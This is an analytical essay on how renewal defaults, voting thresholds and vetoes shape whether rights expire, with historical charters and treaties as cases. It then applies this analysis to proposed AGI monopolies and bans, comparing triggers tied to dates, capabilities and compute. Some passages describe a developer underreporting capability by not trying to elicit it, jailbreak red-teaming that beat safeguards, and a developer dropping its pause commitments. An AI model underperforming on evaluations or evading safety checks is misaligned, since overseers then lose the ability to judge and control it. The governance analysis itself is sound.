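Under each default, some rights survived and others ended. But it took hard work to end a right or restriction that continued by default. Manufacturers petitioned Parliament against the East India Company, and the Bell companies spent years proving that they had opened their networks. The two American banks lost their charters simply because no renewal became law.

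### When the default decides the outcome

Suppose that any action, whether to renew a right or to end it, needs a share q of the votes, and that a share S of the voters want the right to continue. Under default-expire, the right survives only if its supporters can pass a renewal:

S ≥ q

Under default-continue, it ends only if its opponents can pass a termination:

1 − S ≥ q

If S lies between 1 − q and q, neither side has enough votes to reach the threshold q. The right then ends under default-expire and survives under default-continue, although the voters and their opinions are the same.

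| Votes needed to act | Support for the right at which the default decides |
|---|---|
| More than half | Exactly half |
| 60% | Between 40% and 60% |
| Two thirds | Between one third and two thirds |
| Three quarters | Between 25% and 75% |
| All | Anything short of complete agreement |

For example, if 90 states vote under a two-thirds rule, either side needs 60 votes. If 50 states vote to keep the right and 40 vote to end it, the default rule determines the outcome.

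Under simple majority voting, the default hardly matters if everyone votes. It matters more if the rule requires a majority of all members, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did. If 45% of members support a right, 35% oppose it and 20% don't vote, neither side has a majority of the membership, so the default determines whether the right continues.

Renewing a right and ending it may also require different majorities. After Jackson's veto in 1832, renewing the Second Bank's charter required two thirds of both houses, while dissolving the Bank would presumably have required only a simple majority. The Bank's supporters had about 55% of the votes in each house, which was too few to renew the charter but enough to prevent its dissolution.

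The model assumes people vote the same way under either default, but some legislators who would let a law lapse might not vote to repeal it.

### Bodies that can block a decision

A veto player is a person or body whose consent a decision requires. Each additional veto player makes it harder to act, so the default decides the outcome more often. If each body is equally likely to favor or oppose the right, independently of the others, two bodies would disagree half the time and three would disagree three quarters of the time. Real bodies often share the same politics, so they would disagree less often.

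Elbridge Gerry made a similar point in the first US Congress, during a debate on import duties. Gersen recounts that some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal, and Congress included the expiry date.

The United Nations Security Council shows the effect of vetoes under both defaults. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* (2024). The panel's mandate therefore ran out, but the sanctions had no expiry date and stayed in force. The United States could have vetoed any attempt to lift them.

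*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) argues that Council members hesitate to let a resolution pass when they know it will be hard to undo. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran faced this problem because, if Iran broke the agreement after the Council lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto new ones.

They reversed the default. Any of seven states could notify the Council that it believed another state was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so help restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

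Galbraith calls such a clause a trigger termination and breaks it into three parts: who may activate it, what standard they must apply, and how soon it takes effect. Letting a single state activate it makes ending a resolution very easy, and Galbraith would usually prefer a higher threshold, such as two permanent members or a majority of the Council.

### The arithmetic of repeated renewal

Even a right that is likely to win each renewal will eventually lose one. If the chance of renewal is p each time and each term lasts T years, the right lasts on average

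T / (1 − p)

years. With five-year terms and a 90% chance of renewal, this is 50 years. The right outlasts year 20 if it wins four renewals in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

| Chance of each renewal | Share surviving past year 20 | Average life with five-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10 years |
| 75% | 32% | 20 years |
| 90% | 66% | 50 years |
| 95% | 81% | 100 years |
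| 99% | 96% | 500 years |

A few very long-lived rights raise the average. At 90%, half of all rights have ended by year 35.

American state agencies have roughly a 90% chance of surviving a review, excluding Ohio's many small boards. Baugus and Bose report that reviews are typically four to twelve years apart. At those odds, an agency would last on average 40 years with four-year terms and 120 years with twelve-year terms, so the length of the term matters as much as the severity of the review.

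The formula treats every right as equally likely to win renewal, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of all rights have a 99% chance each time and the other half have 81%. The average chance is still 90% at the first renewal, but the average life rises to about 263 years, because the strong rights continue for centuries even though most of the weak ones end early. A high renewal rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the best-defended holder will keep its right.

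At the 0.2% rate at which cities removed cable companies in the 1980s, a company with fifteen-year franchises would last more than 7,000 years on average. This calculation assumes that conditions never change.

### How a right outlives its expiry date

Expiry by default is a weak threat if a lapse would hurt the grantor. Suppose keeping a flawed right for five more years would cost the public $2 billion, but ending it suddenly would cause $5 billion of disruption. A legislator who dislikes the right should still vote to renew it. Unless someone prepares for the right to end, legislators will face the same choice five years later.

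Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, considers the idea that an expiry date works as a "penalty default", a result so unattractive that it pushes Congress to decide. But the more painful the lapse, the more likely Congress is to renew. As a set of American tax cuts approached expiry, Blahous wrote in *The worst of both worlds* that politicians had become addicted to putting sunset provisions in laws they did not intend to end. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* similarly concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible.

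Short extensions can keep a right in force even when no majority supports renewing it. Suppose 40% of a legislature wants a five-year renewal, 35% wants to let the right expire, and 25% wants more time to decide. A five-year renewal fails, but the first and third groups, together 65%, may vote for a three-month extension. Three months later the same thing can happen again.

If the grantor renews early, the original expiry date may never take effect. Broz and Grossman calculate that the Bank of England's charter had an average of 6.2 guaranteed years left when Parliament replaced it. Government finances had worsened much more before very early renewals than before renewals close to the expiry date. Early renewal lets a government that needs money now sell years of the right that a later government could have sold or withheld.

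The Bank's share price tended to fall before a renewal and rise afterward. This may mean that investors took the risk of losing the charter seriously, even though Parliament always renewed it. They may also have worried that a government in deficit would not repay its loans.

Authority can also continue after its expiry date. Section 702 orders can stay in force for about nine months after the law expires, and Tacoma ran its dams for twenty-four years on an expired licence.

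Expiry dates also give opponents a reason to wait. Gersen points out that there is little reason to put political effort into repealing a law in its second year if it will expire in its third. Blocking renewal takes fewer votes and less work than repeal. A short term can therefore protect the holder between renewal dates, as the East India Company's guaranteed terms did.

### What a minority can demand

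When a right expires by default, anyone who can block its renewal can ask for something in return for their votes. If renewal takes two-thirds of the votes, any group with more than a third has this power. Even a group with no objection to the right can use it, as long as the others believe the group would let the right lapse.

Suppose renewal is worth $10 billion to its supporters and would cost a blocking group $1 billion. Both sides would gain from any payment between $1 billion and $10 billion. But if three states can each block renewal and each asks for $4 billion, the demands total $12 billion, and the right may lapse even though everyone would have preferred a deal.

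Russia used the deadline for renewing sanctions on Al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgency in Somalia, to seek a concession on wording. According to Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, it privately threatened to veto the 2023 renewal unless Britain agreed to delete a small piece of text.

If the right continues by default, a minority can also block a vote to end it and demand payment for agreeing. The holder's allies are likely to be in that minority. The default therefore determines who can hold out, and requiring unanimity makes the problem worse under either default.

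### Who profits from renewal

In economics, a rent is income above what a firm could earn in a competitive market. Rent extraction means using political power to obtain part of that income, for example by threatening to let a valuable right expire. Kysar points out that lobbyists profit as well as legislators, because interest groups organize again at each expiry date. Viswanathan's *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (2007) makes the same argument about tax breaks, whose uncertain future gives legislators something to sell.

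Legislators can earn as much by selling a five-year right repeatedly as by selling a permanent right once. Suppose a right is worth $100 million a year to its holder, who receives the money at the start of each year and discounts the future at 5%. A permanent right is then worth $2.1 billion and a five-year right about $455 million. If legislators can get half the value, they can charge $1.05 billion once or about $227 million every five years, which has the same present value.

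A permanent sale leaves later legislators nothing to sell, whereas repeated sales pay each generation and let the grantor charge more if the right proves more valuable than expected. Consistent with this, Broz and Grossman found that a rise in the Bank of England's share price made a renewal more likely.

It also matters whether the payment goes to the public or to politicians. The Bank's cheap loans helped to pay for wars, while a campaign contribution benefits only the legislator who receives it.

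Expiry dates are supposed to make legislators look at new evidence, but Gersen describes how Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on employers. Congress did refuse to renew a tax exclusion for legal services that employers provided to their staff, which expired in 1992. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

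Kysar adds that repeated contact can bring legislators closer to the interest groups they are supposed to judge. If so, more frequent renewals could raise p in the formula above and cancel some of the benefit of shorter terms.

### Why states put end dates in treaties

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) disputes that a treaty with an end date is less serious than a permanent one. It uses a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, most of which states designed to end. In Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, the share is over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

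States use end dates mainly to insure against uncertainty. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) finds that end dates are more common when future gains are hard to predict and when states dislike risk, and less common when using them is burdensome.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 limited exports to raise prices, and each exporting country's quota also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term made the agreement acceptable to both sides. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. In Koremenos's account, the arrangement ended because the United States no longer needed it once coffee prices had stabilized and the Cold War had ended.

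The coffee agreements would look like repeated renewals in a simple count, but each one redistributed the benefits. The expiry date was a way to keep cooperating on new terms, much as it was for Intelsat. If states want a right to expire permanently, they need more than a renegotiation date.

*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make it hard to leave. This would explain why the African coffee producers, like Intelsat's European members, preferred a chance to renegotiate. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that states also take account of the existing laws and institutions around them when they decide how long a treaty should last.

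End dates also seem to make agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate. A state has less reason to fight over each clause if it can reopen the subject in five years. Part of the gap could arise because difficult subjects both take longer to negotiate and call for permanent rules.

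### Opponents, dependence and the default

The default rule is only one possible reason some rights ended. Their opponents may have been better organized, or the grantor may have needed the holder less. The next table applies all three explanations to eight decisions about national monopolies and powers.

| Decision | Default | Organized opposition | Grantor's need for the holder | Did the right survive? |
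|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1781 | Continue | Weak | High | Yes |
| East India Company, 1793 | Continue | Growing | High | Yes, with some cargo space for exporters |
| East India Company, trade with India, 1813 | Continue | Strong | Low | No |
| Bank of England, 1781 | Continue | Weak | High | Yes |
| Bank of England, 1833 | Continue | Moderate | Lower | Yes, with more competition |
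| First Bank of the United States, 1811 | Expire | Strong | Low until war in 1812 | No |
| Second Bank of the United States, 1832 | Expire | Strong | Low | No |
| Section 702, June 2026 | Expire | Strong | High, according to the government | No |

Organized opposition is consistent with the outcome in every row. The grantor's need fits the outcomes less well, because the Bank of England survived in 1833 after the bond market had made the Bank less necessary, and Section 702 lapsed although intelligence officials called it essential. The default rule alone cannot explain why the East India Company kept its monopoly on trade with India in 1793 and lost it in 1813.

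It is easy to call opponents strong after they have won. Comparisons over time are more reliable because fewer things change. Between 1793 and 1813, the East India Company's opponents grew stronger and the government's need for its Indian trade fell, while the default stayed the same. The American bank charters of 1791 and 1816 also had the same default, which suggests that the government's need for money caused the change of mind between 1811 and 1816.

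The three explanations are also compatible. Opponents and financial need change how many people support a right (S in the voting model). The default determines what happens at a given level of support.

A rule will end even under default-continue if support for it falls far enough. Kysar's example is the American ban on travel by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 without an expiry date. Congress removed it in 2008, after scientists agreed that such travel posed little health risk. The mistaken rule lasted fifteen years, but a sunset clause might not have ended it sooner, because Congress could have renewed it before opinion changed.

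### Few cases, and not a random sample

The eight decisions involve only five institutions in two countries. They are famous partly because people fought over them, and charters that ended quietly have attracted less attention. Several decisions also influenced later ones, since the Americans copied parts of the Bank of England's charter and remembered the First Bank when they debated the Second.

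Defaults aren't assigned at random, because a powerful holder can often negotiate for default-continue or avoid an expiry date altogether. Kysar describes a proposed Sunset Act of 1977 that would have put all federal programmes on five-year terms. Interest groups got tax breaks removed from the reviews. If the best-defended rights avoid expiry dates, those that remain under default-expire will be easier to end, and a simple comparison of the two defaults will exaggerate the default's effect.

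The bias can also run the other way, because including temporary tax cuts that Congress always expected to renew makes expiry by default look weaker than it would be for a right that the grantor intended to end.

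## Calendar dates and capability triggers for an exclusive AGI developer

Several proposals for controlling advanced AI include a date or a condition for reconsidering their restrictions. MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, has neither. The philosopher William MacAskill put both into a draft treaty that Forethought published in January 2026.

MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". Nine countries, led by the United States, would found it, and it would start under an interim agreement, as Intelsat did. The members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

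### What MacAskill's deadline requires

The definitive arrangements are due five years after the project develops AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrives in 2028, they are due in 2033. If it arrives in 2043, the members have only two years to negotiate. If it arrives in 2050, the members have to settle its permanent government in 2045, five years before it exists.

The 2045 date is still useful because it makes the members reconsider a monopoly that has not produced what they set it up to build. But they would be negotiating over a system whose abilities and dangers they could only guess at.

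The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. MacAskill notes that this is a much higher bar than some people use. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AI has met this definition, though the draft does not specify who appoints the committee. Read literally, the definition includes physical work, so the project's systems might outperform every human scientist for years without starting the five-year countdown if robots still cost more than people for jobs such as plumbing.

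The draft also has no provision for what happens if the talks fail. The original Intelsat agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, but MacAskill's draft has no such clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty ends according to its own provisions or when all the parties consent. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for new arrangements but no date on which the old ones stop, so the monopoly would probably continue. A state that wanted the monopoly to end could argue that the word "interim" shows the members meant it to lapse.

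Leaving is no easier, because MacAskill's draft has no exit clause. Under the same convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without one unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

### How the votes would fall

The United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions, which include amending the treaty, need two thirds. If renewing or ending the monopoly also counts as a major decision, the default matters a great deal:

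| | Monopoly expires by default | Monopoly continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| United States wants to keep it | Needs another 14.7 points to renew it | Can keep it alone |
| United States wants to end it | Can end it alone | Needs another 14.7 points to end it |

The other eight founding members share 15%, which brings the founders' total to 67%, just over two thirds. Together, the founders could renew the monopoly against the wishes of every other member. If the United States wanted a renewal, opponents would need about 70% of all the votes held by other members to stop it.

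The United States could have a larger share of the vote than its 52% share of equity, because companies can buy equity but do not get votes. If companies bought the 23% that is for sale, and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 points. That is 78% of the vote, enough to pass a major decision alone. In MacAskill's explanation of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which guards against this, but the treaty text leaves that requirement out.

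Physical safeguards might give the smaller founders more power than their votes do. The project would encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If most founders thought the monopoly had run out, they could refuse to unlock the next model. MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, that the United States might not accept the switches.

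### End terms in proposals for a ban

Other proposals would stop everyone from building superintelligence, at least at first. Nobody would hold an exclusive right, but the drafters still had to decide when the ban should end.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a first phase that would prevent superintelligence for twenty years. This is a minimum rather than a fixed term, since the plan's stated aim is a solution that lasts "at least 20 years". Later phases would build stable international institutions and then a science of controllable AI, and the plan's summary gives no date for either.

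The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets no expiry date. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years. Amending the agreement requires consensus on the council, so either country alone could keep the ban in force. MIRI's commentary suggests conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but the article on duration contains no such conditions.

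A country could withdraw from MIRI's agreement on twelve months' notice, but it would not be free to develop AI. It would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips as it left, and the remaining members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

An October 2025 statement, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, demands a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no date for the ban to end and names nobody to judge whether either condition has been met. Both conditions are minimum requirements, so a government could accept that they had been met and still keep the ban.

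Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI end after five years, and that a new organization spend that time working out conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would give them time to learn what the conditions should be, but a deadlock would end the limits whether or not AI had become safer.

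### Choosing a date when forecasts differ by twenty years

Finke rates a calendar date high on ease of verification but low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the danger has passed.

The spread of forecasts from 2026 suggests how inaccurate a calendar date could be. In October, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. In a November debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median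 superforecaster 2047.

The table applies these forecasts to a ten-year monopoly that ends in 2037 and to MacAskill's deadline. It treats each forecaster's milestone as AGI.

| Forecast | Year of AGI | A monopoly ending in 2037 would end | MacAskill's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2029 at the latest | At least 8 years after AGI | 2034 at the latest |
| Erdil | 2040 | 3 years before AGI | 2045 |
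| Superforecasters | 2047 | 10 years before AGI | 2045 |
| Experts | 2050 | 13 years before AGI | 2045 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, and the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before some of the year's largest advances. But negotiators could not count on the forecasts converging before they had to choose a date. A compromise date around 2040 would not help much, since it would be about a decade too late under the shortest forecast and a decade too early under the longest.

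AI can also change a great deal while states are still negotiating. Intelsat's members took twenty-seven months to agree on their second treaty. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI has to work out unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

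*The scramble*, an essay on preparing for superintelligence, doubts that governments will have years for such a process. It expects the first phase to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when about fifteen people made the key decisions in thirteen days. In that case, a deadline five years after AGI would come too late for the most urgent choices, but it could still affect who controls AI afterward if states had a text ready.

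Finke points out that a known expiry date also lets developers use the final years of the restrictions to prepare for their end. They could build data centres and hire researchers without breaking any rules, so the race would partly restart before the monopoly ended.

### Who decides that AI has reached the trigger

A capability-indexed term would adjust to fast or slow progress, if the members could agree on what to measure.

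Suppose a treaty had ended the monopoly once a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup but 70.3% on the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. Whether the trigger had been met would depend on which setup the treaty used, a detail that drafters could easily have left to a technical annex. Once models score 100%, the test also cannot measure further progress, so a second, higher trigger would need a different test.

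Nobody would claim that solving ARC-AGI-3 amounts to AGI. A broader definition is closer to what the states care about but gives them more to argue over. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. MacAskill's definition also depends on cost, so a rise in the price of electricity could delay AGI under his definition.

The holder would also control much of the evidence about whether AGI has arrived. In MacAskill's plan, a finding that it has arrived starts a countdown toward the possible loss of the monopoly, and the members receive a share of the profits in the meantime, so the project and its member governments would both gain from a late finding. Microsoft and OpenAI at least had opposing financial interests in a declaration of AGI, so they could have been expected to argue opposite sides.

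The project could get a low score without falsifying anything. MIRI's draft observes that a new way of prompting can make an old AI perform much better on an important test. A developer that made little effort to find such methods could honestly report that its model had failed.

Outside testers are the obvious remedy. MIRI's draft lets a technical body require tests of newly trained models and run them at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, would start a pause when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate models, judged the risk unacceptable. The same institutes could also decide when a monopoly's countdown should begin, but they would need legal access to the project's unreleased systems and would have to employ staff who understood them.

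A measure of ability also doesn't show whether AI has become safe to share. If the monopoly ended when AGI arrived, every other developer could start building it just as it became most dangerous. MacAskill's five years allow some time to solve the safety problems, but there is no particular reason to think that solving them will take five years.

Finke therefore prefers conditions based on preparedness, such as progress in safety research and government plans for mass unemployment. But safety is harder to test than ability. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. Under a treaty that used the first result as its trigger, this system would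 have been certified as safe.

A developer may also change a condition before having to obey it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made unilateral commitments to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped those commitments before it had to pause under them. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that critics later cited this decision against the company.

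An exclusive developer could pause without falling behind competitors, so it would have one less reason than an ordinary company to abandon its promises. But member governments that wanted more income or military power could still pressure it into revising them. MacAskill's draft has the project follow a "responsible scaling policy", the same kind of document that contained Anthropic's commitments. Agreeing on the policy would require two thirds of the votes, which is a stronger protection than a company's own policy has.

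### Computing thresholds that lose their meaning

Many proposals use the amount of computation in a training run because it is easier to measure than a model's ability. Under MacAskill's draft, members could train a model with more than 10^27 operations only if the project approved and inspectors checked that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

That threshold was too high to protect a monopoly even in the year he proposed it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier. A company in a member state could have trained these models without asking the project, because they used less than a tenth of the threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute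 had typically been too high, so outsiders would have found it hard to choose a better number.

A fixed threshold also weakens with time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at C has to fall to

C / gᵗ

after t years to keep blocking the same systems. MIRI's draft uses an estimate of threefold gains a year, while Ho and colleagues put them at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At the faster rate, the computation required falls 216-fold in three years.

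| Years after signing | Threshold needed with threefold gains | Threshold needed with sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

MIRI proposes a much lower limit of 10^24 operations. With sixfold gains a year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would fall below that limit in a little over two and a half years. Progress is also uneven. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A treaty that lowered its threshold on a fixed schedule could suddenly fall behind after an invention like that.

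MIRI would slow the drift by banning research on more efficient training. An exclusive developer could not follow the same rule, because finding better methods would be part of its job. It might keep its discoveries secret for a while, but departing staff would know them, and outsiders could make some of the same discoveries independently.

If the threshold never changes, the monopoly will gradually end, at a time nobody chose. If it can be lowered, whoever adjusts it decides how much of the field stays closed. MacAskill leaves that decision to the project. Changing the threshold is not on his list of major decisions, so a simple majority would be enough and the United States could make the change alone. A safer arrangement would give the power to an outside body and have each reduction lapse after a year or two unless that body confirmed it.

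### When it is dangerous for a monopoly to lapse

Patents are a poor guide to how long an AGI monopoly should last, because arguments about patent length depend on how much reward an inventor needs. When a drug patent expires, competitors usually do nothing worse than sell the drug for less. An AGI monopoly is meant to contain a danger, which does not shrink when the developer recovers its costs.

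The choice of default can be put in terms of two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that ending the monopoly would still be unsafe when the members reach the deadline without agreement. Let L be the loss from ending it too soon and M the loss from continuing it when it is no longer needed. Expiry by default has the smaller expected loss when

p × L < (1 − p) × M

which is the same as p < M / (L + M). If ending too soon is nine times as bad as continuing too long, the monopoly should expire by default only if there is less than a 10% chance that ending it would be unsafe. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%.

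People who fear extinction will set L so high that almost any chance of danger justifies continuing. MIRI argues that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and that leaders can always end a long halt early if they decide a shorter one is enough. This is a good argument for a ban that applies to everyone, but a weaker one for a monopoly, because the holder could use the extra years to make itself harder to replace, as the East India Company did.

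People who worry about entrenchment answer that M could also be permanent, because a government that controlled the only superintelligence might never have to give it up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called an AI monopoly "terrible" and argued against a large gap between what the public has and what a company or government project has. His group's plan would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

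There are also practical limits to how long any restriction can last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) defends a plan in which the United States and China jointly control AI development, and gives several reasons to finish the work within a decade or two:

- Arms-control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.
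- A country could hide perhaps 1.5% of its chips and build a dangerous system with them in somewhat more than a decade.
- Training keeps getting cheaper, until a university's computers might be enough.

These limits would also apply to an exclusive developer, because its monopoly depends on finding everyone else's chips. A fifty-year monopoly might therefore become unenforceable long before it legally expired.

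MacAskill's reasoning may support a shorter term than he chose. If most of the benefit comes from being able to pause for a few months while AI is improving very fast, the monopoly might be needed for only a year or two after AGI. He has also become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

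States could make an early end to the monopoly less dangerous by separating it from the safety rules. When the exclusive right expired, other developers could enter, but only with a licence and under continued inspection. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan that works roughly like this from the start, with existing companies training their models in monitored data centres under a capability limit that the United States and China raise together.

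This would bring back some of the competitive pressure that the monopoly was supposed to remove, although nobody could gain much by racing toward a limit that applied to everyone. The inspectors and the licensing body would have to be working before the deadline, and the former monopolist should not issue licences to its rivals.

### Hybrid terms and harder renewals

The order in which a hybrid term combines its date and condition matters as much as the numbers. The table uses MacAskill's numbers, on the assumption that the monopoly actually ends at the deadline.

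| Rule | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | Nobody ever declares AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Five years after AGI | 2033 | 2040 | 2055 | Never |
| Whichever comes first | 2033 | 2040 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Whichever comes last | 2045 | 2045 | 2055 | Never |

Ending the exclusive right at the calendar date or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first, is the only one of these rules that both accounts for AGI arriving early and stops the holder from extending the right forever by disputing the definition of AGI. The drawback is that the right may expire before AGI exists. The members could reduce that risk by allowing renewal at the calendar date, but much would then depend on how hard it is to renew.

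A two-thirds requirement would prevent the United States from renewing the monopoly alone, but it would also let a minority threaten to end the monopoly. If most members believed that a lapse could be catastrophic, a group with just over a third of the votes could demand almost anything for its support. A licensing system that took effect automatically when the monopoly lapsed would weaken this threat, because refusing to renew would no longer mean returning to an unregulated race.

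The required majority could also rise with each renewal. The first might need a simple majority, the second 60%, the third two thirds and the fourth three quarters. With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass the first renewal by itself. It would need another 8 percentage points for the second, about 15 for the third and 23 for the fourth. At the fourth renewal, the founding members together would fall short and would need votes from countries that joined later.

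Rising requirements make sense if the main worry is entrenchment, since the holder has to persuade more members the longer it stays. They make less sense if the main worry is a danger that grows as AI improves. If AGI arrived in the nineteenth year of a monopoly with five-year terms, the hardest vote would come a year later, when a mistaken lapse might do the most damage. Counting renewals from the arrival of AGI would avoid this but bring back the argument over when AGI had arrived. The older charters, licences and treaties don't show whether rising requirements work, because none of them made each renewal harder than the last.

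A rising requirement also has to be at least as hard to amend as to meet. Under MacAskill's draft, a two-thirds vote can amend the treaty, so the founding members could use their 67% to repeal a three-quarters rule shortly before it applied. They could also renew the monopoly years early, while the requirement was still low, much as British governments did with the Bank of England's charter. A treaty could prevent early renewal by forbidding any renewal vote more than a year before the deadline.
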